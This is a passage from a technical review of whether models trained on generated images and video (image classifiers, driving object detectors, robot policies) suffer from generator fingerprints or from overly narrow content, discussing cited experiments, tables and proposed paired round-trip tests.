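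Compared with classifiers trained on photographs, those trained on generated images lost the least accuracy on depth maps and the most on small patches. Results for low frequencies alone closely followed those for complete images, but the loss was larger for high frequencies alone. Captions improved the results for complete images, depth maps and low frequencies, but hardly changed those for small patches or high frequencies. Adamkiewicz and colleagues conclude that newer generators get structure right but texture wrong, and that better prompts cannot fix the texture.

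The paper's description of the filters appears to swap the two names. It defines the high-pass images as keeping frequencies up to 20% of the Nyquist frequency and the low-pass images as keeping those above 80%, which is the reverse of what the terms mean. The results make more sense with the names exchanged. Training and testing on low-pass photographs reduced accuracy from 73.0% to 64.5%, a plausible drop for images that retain only the lowest fifth of their frequencies.

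Adamkiewicz and colleagues ran the control that Geng and colleagues lacked. They passed the real training photographs through the encoder and decoder of three generators, trained models on the output and tested them on unaltered photographs. The main results appear as plots, but an appendix gives exact figures for this control.

| Training photographs | Complete images | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only |
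|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 73.0% | 64.5% | 51.6% |
| Round trip, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 70.5% | 63.1% | 37.6% |
| Round trip, Stable Diffusion XL | 69.7% | 62.8% | 37.1% |
| Round trip, Flux | 70.6% | 63.4% | 37.7% |

The round trip gives every class the decoder's fingerprint and removes some fine detail, but doesn't change the content. A classifier restricted to high frequencies lost about 14 points, so what it learned from decoded texture transferred poorly to real texture. A classifier given the whole image lost only 2 to 3 points, presumably because it could use other cues.

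This is the best available estimate of the harm from a decoder fingerprint shared by all classes, and it is small. When the training images were fully generated, performance fell by 27.5 points with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 53.7 points with Flux-dev. The round trip accounts for about 9% of the first drop and 4% of the second, and part of that must come from the missing detail rather than the fingerprint. The estimate excludes any traces left by the denoiser. It also assumes that the decoder does no more harm in a narrow set of generated images than in a varied set of photographs, where the network has more cues to choose from.

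The tests on depth maps and patches are harder to interpret. A depth map removes texture, but also colour, lighting and background blur. Adamkiewicz and colleagues noticed that newer generators tend to place the object in the centre against a plain or blurred background, so a depth map hides some of this sameness too. A classifier that works from small patches would do badly whether the generated textures were wrong or accurate but too uniform. Both results could therefore be explained by generated images being too narrow in content.

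### Images that are too typical

Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured that narrowness by drawing a neighbourhood around each real image in CLIP's feature space. Density reflects how many generated images fall inside these neighbourhoods, and coverage is the share of neighbourhoods that contain at least one generated image. A generator that draws every fox as the same close-up portrait would put many images into a few neighbourhoods, giving high density but low coverage.

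Accuracy on photographs tended to rise with coverage and fall with density. Captions raised coverage and lowered density, especially for the generators that had done worst with class names. But the generators Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion XL and Sana had low density as well as low coverage, so their images must have differed from photographs in some way other than being too typical.

Low coverage can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy on photographs while barely affecting its accuracy on generated test images. Suppose unusual views make up 20% of photographs but only 1% of generated images. A classifier that misclassifies all of these views and nothing else has an error rate of 1% on generated images and 20% on photographs. The harm depends on how much more common a view is in reality than in the training set, which here is 20 times. Odunlami and colleagues prove that if this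 ratio has an upper limit and the network is flexible enough, a classifier trained on generated images approaches the best possible accuracy on real ones as the training set grows.

They also prove a bound for cases where generated and real images do not overlap, provided that the classifier's output and the true label probabilities both change only gradually between similar images. The extra error is limited by the probability that a real image is far from all the generated ones. A faint fingerprint moves an image only slightly, so it should have little effect on such a classifier, whereas content missing from the generated set leaves some photographs far from any training image. However, trained networks often change their output abruptly between similar images, so the theorem does not rule out harm from a fingerprint.

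A different argument for narrow content compares how well classifiers transfer from photographs to generated images and from generated images to photographs. Wang, Schmedding and Huber (2023), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Deep Generative Data*, reason that if generated images contained distorted objects, a classifier trained on photographs should have trouble recognising them. They first set aside unrealistic textures, arguing that a generator trained on photographs learns their appearance directly. They tested this reasoning on CIFAR-10 with two generators, the diffusion-based LSGM and the GAN StyleGAN-XL. A classifier trained on photographs recognised 93.5% of LSGM's images and 98.7% of StyleGAN-XL's. On test photographs, a classifier trained on LSGM's images scored 85.6% and one trained on StyleGAN-XL's scored 78.9%, compared with 91.8% for one trained on photographs.

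Wang and colleagues conclude that the generators leave out rare combinations, such as a car in the sea, but the way they selected images weakens this argument. They kept a generated image only if an existing classifier, trained on photographs, assigned it to a class with a probability above 0.8. This removes many of the images that a photograph-trained classifier would probably misclassify, which raises such a classifier's accuracy on generated images and narrows the training set for classifiers trained on generated images.

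Other studies have found the same asymmetry without that filter. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that a classifier trained on photographs recognised generated images fairly well, while classifiers trained on those generated images did badly on photographs. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) reports that classifiers for trauma images recognised more of the generated examples than of matched real ones.

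It is not universal, though. In *Diversity is Definitely Needed*, Shipard, Wiliem and colleagues (2023) took a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained its last layer on CIFAR-10 photographs. It recognised 76.6% of photographs but 63.8% of images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. A network trained on images from that generator scored 60.1% on photographs, so transfer was about equally poor in both directions.

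Even a clear asymmetry would not rule out a fingerprint. A network trained on photographs has had to tolerate varied noise and compression, so a mismatch in fine texture could harm it much less than it would harm a network trained on one generator's output.

### One experiment, two explanations

Yamaguchi and Fukuda also argue for narrow content, using a procedure much like the one Geng and colleagues used to argue for artifacts. They added noise to CIFAR-10 photographs and used the diffusion model EDM to remove it, increasing the amount of added noise from one version of the training set to the next. They then trained a ResNet-18 on each version and tested it on unaltered photographs.

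| Denoising steps, out of 100 | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|
| 0 (unaltered photographs) | 89.52% |
| 30 | 88.84% |
| 50 | 87.41% |
| 70 | 85.76% |
| 100 (fully generated) | 84.15% |

Any trace that the last denoising steps leave should already be present after 30 steps, but those 30 steps caused only 0.68 of the 5.37 points lost. Most of the loss came with larger changes to the picture. A similar network trained from random weights also has difficulty distinguishing EDM's images from photographs, which makes a fingerprint a less likely cause here.

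Yamaguchi and Fukuda then ran a classifier trained on photographs on the altered images and measured the entropy of its output, −Σ p ln p over the class probabilities. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and 0.69 when two classes split it evenly. Entropy fell as the number of steps rose, so the images became easier to classify. In a plot of the classifier's features, generated images clustered near the middle of the real ones, with few near the outer edge. The share of real images that lay within the range of the generated ones also fell. These results are better evidence for narrow content than the heat maps, which stayed the same throughout.

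Yamaguchi and Fukuda attribute the narrowing to denoising itself, because each step moves an image towards a more probable one:

x_new = x + (s/2) · ∇ log p(x) + √s · z

where s is the step size, ∇ log p(x) points towards more probable images and z is fresh random noise. But the noise pushes images away from the most probable ones again. With an accurate gradient and small enough steps, the two effects balance and the samples cover the whole distribution. The narrowing is therefore more likely to come from errors in the learned gradient, or from the way the sampler takes its steps, than from denoising in principle.

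### Changing the content and keeping the decoder

A stronger test of whether narrow content affects accuracy is to vary the content of the generated images while keeping the generator's final stage, the decoder, unchanged. The decoder's fingerprint then stays much the same, so it cannot explain a change in accuracy.

Shipard and colleagues trained classifiers only on images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4. When they used the plain prompt "an image of a" plus the class name, accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs was about 60%. They then varied the prompts and settings, including by requesting other visual styles, to make the images more diverse without trying to make them more realistic. Accuracy rose to 81%. The same approach raised accuracy from 29.7% to 45.6% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and from 36.2% to 42.5% on satellite images.

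In another experiment, they replaced the text prompt with blends of the CLIP features of real photographs, taking 60 photographs per class. Blending all 60 at once pulls every result towards the average, while blending three at random leaves more variety. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 35.0% when they blended all 60 and 52.6% when they blended three, with the same photographs and generator.

These results are good evidence that variety matters, but they provide little evidence about how much harm a fingerprint does at full resolution. Shipard and colleagues shrank the CIFAR-10 images from 512 × 512 to 32 × 32 pixels, which removes any pattern that repeats more often than every 32 original pixels. That includes the decoder's grid, which repeats every eight pixels or fewer.

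In *Fast and Useful*, Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues (2026) worked with larger images and followed up on the finding that distilled generators make especially poor training data. A distilled generator imitates a slower base model in a few large steps. In tests by Adamkiewicz and colleagues, training on images from the distilled version of Stable Diffusion XL gave 10.3% accuracy, compared with 30.5% for the full model.

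Bartkowiak and colleagues suspected that the early steps, which settle the layout, had lost variety. One cause of such a loss is guidance, a standard way to make a generator follow its prompt more closely. The model predicts the next change to the image once with the prompt and once without it, and combines the two:

v = v_without + g · (v_with − v_without)

At g = 1, this is the prediction with the prompt. A larger g exaggerates the prompt's effect, which makes images more typical of their class.

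They trained a small add-on for the first step of FLUX.2-klein, a distilled generator that normally takes four steps. With the add-on, the first step jumps to an intermediate state like one the base model would reach without guidance. They then switched the add-on off, and the original generator finished the image in a single step. The decoder also kept its original weights.

A ResNet-50 trained on 500 images per class from the original generator recognised 17.1% of photographs from a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 43.8% when the generator had the add-on. On all 1,000 classes, the add-on raised accuracy from 8.4% to 34.2%. The gain depended on removing guidance. When the add-on imitated a base model with a guidance weight of 4, accuracy was 20.1%, compared with 43.2% for an unguided base model under the same conditions. With the original generator, increasing the number of images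 per class from 100 to 1,281 hardly improved accuracy.

Both sets of images should contain any fingerprint from the final step and the decoder, so such a fingerprint cannot explain most of this 26.7-point difference. But the first step shapes the low frequencies, where Cozzolino and colleagues found traces of the diffusion process, so the add-on may have changed those traces as well as the content. Bartkowiak and colleagues also did not report whether a synthetic-image detector recognises the two sets equally well.

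The add-on trained on ImageNet classes also improved classifiers for car models and pet breeds, where small details matter. Tasks therefore don't divide cleanly into detailed ones where texture matters and broad ones where variety matters, as the results for aircraft and ImageNet might suggest.

### Shape, texture and sensitivity to noise

Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024), in *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, found that networks trained only on images from text-to-image models preferred shape to texture. If the networks had learned to classify by faulty texture, they might be expected to prefer texture in general. The study tested networks that other researchers had trained, using pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as the knife with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of shape choices among the answers that match either the shape or the texture.

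The fairest comparison is between CLIP models trained on equal numbers of real or generated images. With 64 million images, the model trained on real images had a shape bias of 51%, and the one trained on generated images had 54%. With 371 million, the figures were 52% and 58%. A network trained on 16 million generated images to recognise ImageNet classes also had a higher shape bias than any of the supervised networks trained on photographs, although the networks in that comparison also differed in design and training method.

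This is evidence against the claim that such networks generally rely on texture artifacts, but it is consistent with the finding that generated texture is poor. Singh and colleagues suggest that generated images vary a lot in shape and too little in texture, which would push a network towards shape. Alternatively, a network that had learned a generator's version of elephant skin might fail to recognise real elephant skin, and so choose the shape instead. The test uses textures from real images, so it cannot show whether a network responds to a generator's traces.

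Changing the prompts can change a network's shape bias even when the generator stays the same, which suggests that content matters more than the fingerprint. Singh and colleagues compared three networks of the same design, each trained on 16 million images from the same Stable Diffusion generator. Shape bias was 56% when the prompts were class names, 45% when they included detailed captions, and 69% when they came from a list of phrases such as "high-quality photo of". The network trained on images from captions had the lowest shape bias but the highest accuracy on ImageNet photographs, 60%, so a preference for shape is not by itself a sign of better training data.

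Networks trained on generated images were much more sensitive to noise, blur and compression. The version of CLIP trained on 371 million real images kept 52% of its accuracy on corrupted photographs, while the one trained on generated images kept 31%. A third version, trained on a mixture of the same total size, also kept 52%. Singh and colleagues suggest that networks learn to tolerate such flaws from real photographs, which already contain them, but not from generated images, which lack them.

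They also changed each pixel by at most one brightness level out of 255, in the direction that would most mislead the network. The network trained on photographs kept 12% of its accuracy, and the one trained on generated images kept 4%. Such targeted changes do far more harm than an arbitrary pattern of the same strength, but they show that a small change to an image can abruptly change these networks' output. A faint difference in texture between generated images and photographs could therefore affect the networks more than its size suggests.

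One could test this by passing the real test photographs through the training generator's encoder and decoder before classification. If accuracy rose, the mismatch in fine texture had been lowering it, and the size of the rise would measure the effect. If accuracy stayed low, the cause would more likely be narrow or incorrect content. Geng et al. and Adamkiewicz et al. altered only the training images and did not report this reverse test.

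## Driving perception and robot policies trained on generated video

Developers of self-driving cars and robots train models on generated video because some of the footage they need is dangerous or slow to film, such as near-collisions and unfamiliar household tasks. The models learn to predict labels, which are 3D boxes around vehicles and pedestrians for driving, or arm movements for robots. How developers attach these labels to generated frames determines whether the generator's fingerprint can predict them.

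### Where the labels come from

Driving generators usually start from a layout made up of a road map and a 3D box for each object. The generator draws what each of the car's cameras would see, and the boxes become the labels. If a developer regenerates a whole real dataset from its own layouts, each object appears about equally often in real and generated frames, so the fingerprint is of little use for predicting which objects are present. If the developer instead adds objects to recorded scenes, those objects are more common in generated frames, and the fingerprint can help a model predict them. Some generators use only a written prompt, so people have to draw the boxes afterwards.

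A developer can generate a video of a robot carrying out an instruction, then have a second network infer the movements from the frames. Alternatively, the robot's policy can choose each movement, and a video generator, called a world model, then gives the policy the view the camera would capture next.

### What video adds to the fingerprint

Many video generators compress time as well as space, so their latent decoder produces several frames from each latent time step. This is upsampling along the time axis, and the earlier calculation for a row of pixels also applies to one pixel's values in successive frames. A decoder that doubles the number of frames twice could leave patterns that repeat every two and every four frames. At 24 frames per second, these would flicker 12 and 6 times per second. None of the driving and robot studies discussed here checked for such patterns.

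Other generators decode each frame separately. The robot world model in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025), for example, uses the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator. Any grid that such a decoder leaves can stay at the same pixels while the scene moves. As with averaged images, combining frames weakens the changing texture but not the grid, so a downstream model that uses several frames may learn the grid more easily.

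Generated video can also flicker visibly. *Are AI-Generated Driving Videos Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xiang, Rastogi and Zhang, 2025) lists abrupt changes between frames, such as a cyclist's bicycle disappearing and returning, among the common faults of generated driving clips. A downstream model that sees several frames can use these faults to recognize generated clips, but they depend on the scene, so they are not a fingerprint.

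### Adding edited scenes to real driving data

*Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (Zeng, Wu et al., 2025) introduces Dream4Drive, which inserts 3D models of objects into recorded scenes. Maps of depth, surface direction and edges describe the background, and a rendered image and a mask describe the new object. A diffusion model then generates the whole video from these inputs, including shadows and reflections, so its decoder's fingerprint should cover the entire frame and not just the object.

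They inserted ten kinds of object into seven scenes and took six frames from each of the 70 resulting videos. This gave 420 generated samples, which they added to the 28,130 real ones in nuScenes, a standard driving dataset. They trained the object detector StreamPETR on the mixture and tested it on real nuScenes frames. With the shortest training schedule, average precision for cars rose from 56.2 to 60.0 out of 100.

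The table shows mean average precision over all ten kinds of object. "Pasted objects" means the researchers rendered the same 3D models directly into the real frames without running the video generator.

| Training schedule | Real only | Real plus pasted objects | Real plus generated frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 36.1 | 40.1 | 40.7 |
| Twice as long | 42.2 | 42.9 | 43.6 |
| Three times as long | 43.1 | 43.1 | 44.5 |

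Doubling the training time on real data alone raised the score by 6.1 points, more than the generated frames did. Zeng and colleagues point out that earlier studies trained a model on generated data and then real data, but compared it with one trained for half as long. When they trained both for the same time, at a lower resolution, the model trained on real data alone scored 38.4, while those that also used data from the two best earlier generators scored 38.1 and 37.1.

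The pasted objects partly control for the fingerprint, since they add the same content without passing the frames through the video generator. The generated frames did 0.6 to 1.4 points better, so any harm from the fingerprint was smaller than the benefit of more realistic pictures. The comparison doesn't isolate the fingerprint, because the pasted objects lack shadows and may have edges that an object detector could learn as a local trace.

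Adding more generated scenes reduced the benefit. With 35 edited scenes instead of seven, the score fell from 40.7 to 39.7 at the shortest schedule, and at the middle schedule it was 42.3, almost the same as with real data alone. Zeng and colleagues suggest that too many unusual scenes dilute the ordinary ones. A larger share of fingerprinted frames could have the same effect. But the number of generated frames cannot be the only cause, because doubling the set by changing the weather and lighting of the original 420 samples raised the score to 41.2, while doubling it by editing seven more scenes lowered the score to 40.4.

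They also regenerated the nuScenes validation set and tested an object detector trained only on real frames. Its nuScenes detection score fell from 47.9 to 39.1, or 82% of its original value. Half of this score is mean average precision, which fell from 36.1 to 24.4, or 68% of its original value. The other half measures how accurately the detector estimates the position, size and motion of the objects it finds. The drop in score may come from unfamiliar texture, badly drawn objects or bounding boxes that no longer fit. It does not measure learned reliance on the fingerprint, because the detector had never trained on generated frames.

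### Generating what the object detector misses

In *DriveDreamer-RSI*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) use the mistakes of an object detector, StreamPETR, to choose what to generate. In each of three rounds, they select the 75 validation scenes where StreamPETR does worst and find similar scenes in the training set. An AI agent edits the first frame of each of these training scenes, mostly by inserting the kinds of object that StreamPETR misses, and a video generator continues the scene from the edited frame. They then retrain StreamPETR on all the real and generated data.

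The table gives results at the higher of two resolutions. "Replay" means regenerating nearly the whole training set from its original first frames and layouts.

| Training data | Generated frames per real frame | Mean average precision | nuScenes detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0 | 39.82 | 48.56 |
| Replay | 0.94 | 41.89 | 51.61 |
| Targeted, first round | 0.17 | 44.17 | 53.98 |
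| Targeted, third round | 0.48 | 45.98 | 55.74 |

All the test frames were real. The researchers edited only training scenes, so no validation images entered the training set, but they used the validation results to decide what to generate. The scores may therefore overstate the improvement on new roads.

Every model trained for 24 passes through its data. If a pass includes the generated frames, the replay model had 94% more training steps than the real-only model, which could explain some of its gain. Extra steps cannot explain why targeted data did better than replay, because the targeted sets were smaller. Resolution affected scores even more than either kind of generated data did. A real-only model trained at 448 × 256 pixels scored 31.27, more than 8 points below one trained at 1024 × 576.

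Replay and targeted data come from the same video generator, so most of the difference between them probably reflects content. The comparison matters because targeting makes the fingerprint more informative about the labels. In the third round, clips with successful insertions contained an average of about nine added boxes, often for rare objects such as bicycles. An object detector could learn to predict bicycles more often when it recognises a generated frame. Even so, average precision for bicycles on real frames rose with targeted data and fell with replay.

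Average precision can hide this kind of reliance because it depends on how an object detector ranks its detections, and every frame in a real test set lacks the fingerprint. Suppose the missing fingerprint lowers every bicycle score by a fifth. A real bicycle's score drops from 0.40 to 0.32, and the score for a postbox that looks like a bicycle drops from 0.30 to 0.24. The ranking and the average precision stay the same, but a car that responds only to scores above 0.35 no longer responds to the bicycle.

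### Driving videos made from prompts alone

Xiang and colleagues tested five-second driving videos that they generated from written prompts using three general-purpose generators, Veo 3, Pika and Sora. People labelled the objects in every frame. An automatic evaluator then scored each clip for visual quality, plausible motion and obedience to traffic rules. The researchers kept only clips that scored above 0.2 out of 1, which removed about half.

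The table compares training on unfiltered and filtered clips, using the same number of generated frames for each. For tests on real images, the training set also included real images from the same collection. The tracking score penalises missed objects, false detections and confusion between objects. The segmentation score measures how well predicted regions overlap the correct ones.

| Task and network | Test images | Real only | With unfiltered clips | With filtered clips |
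|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, DETR | Generated | – | 23.5 | 33.2 |
| Detection, YOLOv8 | Generated | – | 23.2 | 30.2 |
| Tracking, ByteTrack | Generated | – | 48.7 | 51.9 |
| Tracking, MOTR | Generated | – | 46.3 | 68.6 |
| Detection, DETR | Real (KITTI) | 42.0 | 39.4 | 44.5 |
| Segmentation, Mask2Former | Real (KITTI-360) | 60.5 | 60.3 | 61.4 |

The largest improvements are on generated test clips, so they are weak evidence of performance on camera images. On real KITTI images, training with unfiltered clips lowered DETR's average precision by 2.6 points, and training with filtered clips raised it by 2.5. Both sets came from the same three generators, so the presence of their fingerprints alone cannot explain the 5.1-point difference. The filter could still have changed the mixture of generators or removed clips with stronger traces, since it also checks for blur, noise and flickering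 exposure. The comparison holds the amount of generated data constant, but no control separates the effect of the fingerprint from that of content or resolution.

### The same street, photographed and rendered

Neural radiance fields (NeRFs), which reconstruct a 3D scene from photographs and render it from any viewpoint, provide a closer match to the paired test. *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (Lindström, Hess and colleagues, 2024) compared real nuScenes frames with renderings of the same moments from the same positions. The renderings came from NeuRAD, a NeRF method for driving scenes. NeuRAD upsamples its output, so its frames may contain periodic patterns as well as visible blur and distortion.

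They tested three object detectors and MapTRv2, a network that draws lane markings and road edges. They then fine-tuned each network on the real training set with some frames replaced by rendered versions. The table gives mean average precision before and after fine-tuning.

| Network | Before: real frames | Before: rendered frames | After: real frames | After: rendered frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
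| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 31.2 | 23.5 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 35.1 | 29.3 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 38.5 | 31.7 |
| MapTRv2 | 64.5 | 54.0 | 64.9 | 56.0 |

Before fine-tuning, the three object detectors lost between 24% and 58% of their precision on the rendered frames. A detector can find different objects with similar precision, so Lindström and colleagues also measured how well its detections on each real frame agreed with those on the rendered version. Agreement ranged from 46% for FCOS3D to 77% for BEVFormer.

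A rendered frame has the same labels as the photograph it replaces, so whether a frame was real or rendered did not predict its labels during fine-tuning. Training on rendered frames made all four networks less sensitive to the difference between real and rendered images. Performance on real frames hardly changed for three of them. PETR lost 3.5 points, but it lost 4.6 when fine-tuned with only blur, noise and other ordinary alterations, so the rendered frames were probably not the cause.

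Lindström and colleagues' result supports only the claim that an object detector can learn to tolerate the difference between real and artificial frames, with little loss on real frames, if both have the same labels. They used renderings of a reconstructed scene rather than the output of a video generator, and they did not test what happens when rendered frames contain more of some objects than real frames.

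### Policies that work on real robots

*PolaRiS* (2025) reports that visual differences between real scenes and their simulated replicas considerably changed how well robot policies performed, even where people might think the differences negligible. Policies trained on generated video have nevertheless worked on real robots.

In *DREAMGEN*, Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a video generator on recordings of people operating a robot remotely. Given a photograph of a scene and an instruction, the generator produced a video of the robot carrying out the task. An inverse dynamics model, which predicts the movements that lead from one frame to another, then labelled the video with actions. This model had been trained on real recordings, so the generator's fingerprint was new to it when it labelled the generated videos. Any labelling errors the fingerprint caused would have passed into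 the actions used to train the policy.

In one set of experiments, adding generated videos to 10 to 25 real recordings of each task raised average success on real robots. Success rose from 37% to 46.4% for four tasks with a GR1 humanoid, from 23% to 37% for three tasks with a Franka arm, and from 21% to 45.5% for two tasks with a low-cost SO-100 arm.

In another set, the humanoid had to perform 14 behaviours that nobody had recorded, such as pouring water and opening a microwave. A policy trained on real recordings of picking things up and putting them down scored 11.2%, partly because some tasks gave credit for grasping the object. A policy trained only on generated videos, 50 per task, scored 43.2%. In unfamiliar rooms, training on generated videos raised average success over 13 tasks from 0% to 28.5%.

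*World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used the world model by Quevedo and colleagues to train a robot policy by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The policy had already learned from real demonstrations. It attempted each task several times inside the world model, and a vision-language model classified each attempt as a success or failure from the frames. Training then made the movements from successful attempts more likely.

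The table shows how often a real robot succeeded in 50 attempts at each task. The simulator was conventional software that included digital copies of the test scenes. "More imitation" means further training on an equal mix of real demonstrations and successful attempts from the world model.

| Task | Real demonstrations only | More imitation | Trial and error in the simulator | Trial and error in the world model |
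|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 30% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 60% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant in the sink | 4% | 10% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant in the basket | 8% | 17% | 40% | 78% |

Sharma and colleagues note that the policies worked on the real robot despite visible artifacts in the world model's output. They also used a single photograph of the test scene to train a policy to close the drawer. Its success rate rose from 62% to 100%, but it generally became worse at other tasks.

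These results show that a policy trained on generated frames can still work on real ones. They don't show how much the mismatch between the two reduces its success, because neither study trained a policy on an equal number of real recordings of the new behaviours for comparison. A policy can also learn wrong physics from generated frames. Quevedo and colleagues found that their world model tends to overestimate how well unfamiliar actions will turn out.

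Jang and colleagues compared policies trained on output from several generators, including Cosmos, Nvidia's family of video generators, using 7,000 generated examples from each. Generators that followed instructions and physics better tended to produce better policies. Each generator has its own fingerprint, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the fingerprint from that of the content. The policies also ran in a simulator rather than on a real robot.

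### When new behaviours appear only in generated video

Generated video is most useful for behaviours that nobody has recorded, which creates a risk that the generator's fingerprint will correlate with those behaviours. Suppose a developer trains one policy on real recordings of picking things up and generated videos of pouring. The fingerprint and the instruction then each predict the action perfectly, and the policy may learn to use both.

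Suppose the policy adds 2 to the log-odds of pouring if the instruction is to pour and subtracts 2 if it is not. It also adds 3 if the fingerprint is present and subtracts 3 if it is absent. On a generated pouring video, the log-odds are 2 + 3 = 5, a 99.3% probability of pouring. On a real robot, whose camera images lack the fingerprint, the same instruction gives 2 − 3 = −1, or 27%. The robot would usually try to pick up the jug and put it down somewhere else.

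*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) finds that policies learn shortcuts when their training data combines datasets that each lack variety and differ markedly from one another. Combining real recordings of picking up objects with generated videos of pouring would be an extreme example.

The closest evidence that a policy uses provenance to choose actions comes from a conventional simulator, not a video generator. In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained policies to push a T-shaped block to a target, using real examples from a person controlling the robot and simulated examples from a planning program. They then trained small classifiers on the policies' internal values to tell real from simulated scenes. Accuracy was 100% near the input and still 74% to 93% in the last layer,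 just before the policy produced its movements.

Information in the last layer may not affect the robot's movements, so Wei and colleagues also changed the training data. They replaced the real world with a second simulator so they could control every difference. When the two simulators had different physics, making them look identical lowered the policy's success, and giving the policy the simulator's identity restored that success. When the physics matched, making the simulators look identical improved success. The policies had therefore used appearance to choose movements suited to each environment.

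Recognising a real scene still helps a policy on the real robot, so it is not a shortcut. Adding simulated examples to 50 real ones raised success on the robot from 10 to as many as 19 out of 20 attempts. Wei and colleagues matched a policy's movements to similar training examples and found that most of its movements on the real robot resembled real examples, although it had trained on ten times as many simulated ones. The policy seemed to rely on simulated examples in situations that the real ones did not cover. That tendency might help a robot whose only examples of pouring are generated. But the robot may never pour if real camera images lead its policy to behave as in the real recordings.

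One remedy is to stop a policy's features from encoding an example's source. *Generalizable Domain Adaptation for Sim-and-Real Policy Co-Training* (2025) aligns the features of similar real and simulated examples, and reports better performance on real tasks. The method addresses only visual differences, and Wei and colleagues' results suggest that hiding the source could do harm if real and simulated examples also require different movements.

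Success on real robots does not show whether policies learn generator fingerprints as shortcuts. For new behaviours, Jang and colleagues trained the policy on generated video alone, so whether a video was real or generated could not distinguish those behaviours from familiar ones. When they mixed real and generated data, both covered the same tasks. The policy could also identify generated examples without a fingerprint, because they had zeros in place of the robot's joint positions. One of the three policy designs used separate components for real and generated actions.

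In World-Gymnast, trial and error took place almost entirely in generated frames. The further imitation training is a better test of whether a policy learns generator fingerprints as shortcuts, because it mixed real demonstrations with generated attempts at a particular set of tasks. Average success over the four real-robot tasks was 29% both before and after this imitation training, compared with 68% after trial and error in the world model. This could happen if the policy had learned to behave differently in generated frames, but Sharma and colleagues suggest that it overfitted to generated examples and learned from attempts wrongly judged successful. The two training methods also differ in other ways.

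### A paired test for an object detector and a policy

As of December 2026, no one appears to have measured and published how much a driving object detector or a robot policy relies on a video generator's fingerprint. The round-trip test described earlier, which compares a model's output on real images before and after they pass through the generator's encoder and decoder, would suit both.

For driving, one could train StreamPETR on real nuScenes frames plus generated frames with added bicycles. A control would train on the real frames alone, at the same resolution and for the same number of steps. Both models would then process real validation clips before and after the video generator's autoencoder encodes and decodes them. The autoencoder should process each clip whole so that any compression across time leaves its usual trace.

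The main measurement would be the average change in score for real bicycles, minus the same change in the control. The researchers should also count bicycle detections in clips without bicycles, and compare the change in score for bicycles with the change for object types they did not add. A similar change across all object types would suggest a general response to decoded frames rather than a learned link with bicycles.

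One could train a robot policy on real recordings of picking things up and generated videos of pouring. Either every example or none should include the robot's joint positions, and the same components should produce all the actions. The same inverse dynamics model should label both sources, so that the labeling method does not create a difference between their actions. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) similarly compares training sets that differ only in appearance, only in physics, or in both.

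The policy would then control a real robot, with its camera frames either unaltered or passed through the autoencoder first. If the policy relies on the decoder's fingerprint, passing the frames through the autoencoder should make it pour more often when told to pour, and pick things up less often when told to pick them up. Better performance on pouring alone could mean that the policy had learned pouring from decoded frames and works best on similar ones. To check this, researchers could train a second policy on the same data after passing the real recordings through the autoencoder too, so that the decoder's fingerprint accompanies both behaviours.

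Such a test needs many attempts. At a success rate near 50%, the standard error is 16 percentage points for 10 attempts and 7 for 50. The difference between two conditions with 50 attempts each has a standard error of 10 points, so only a large effect would be detectable. Researchers could detect smaller effects without running the robot by feeding the policy recorded camera frames before and after the round trip and comparing the movements it predicts.
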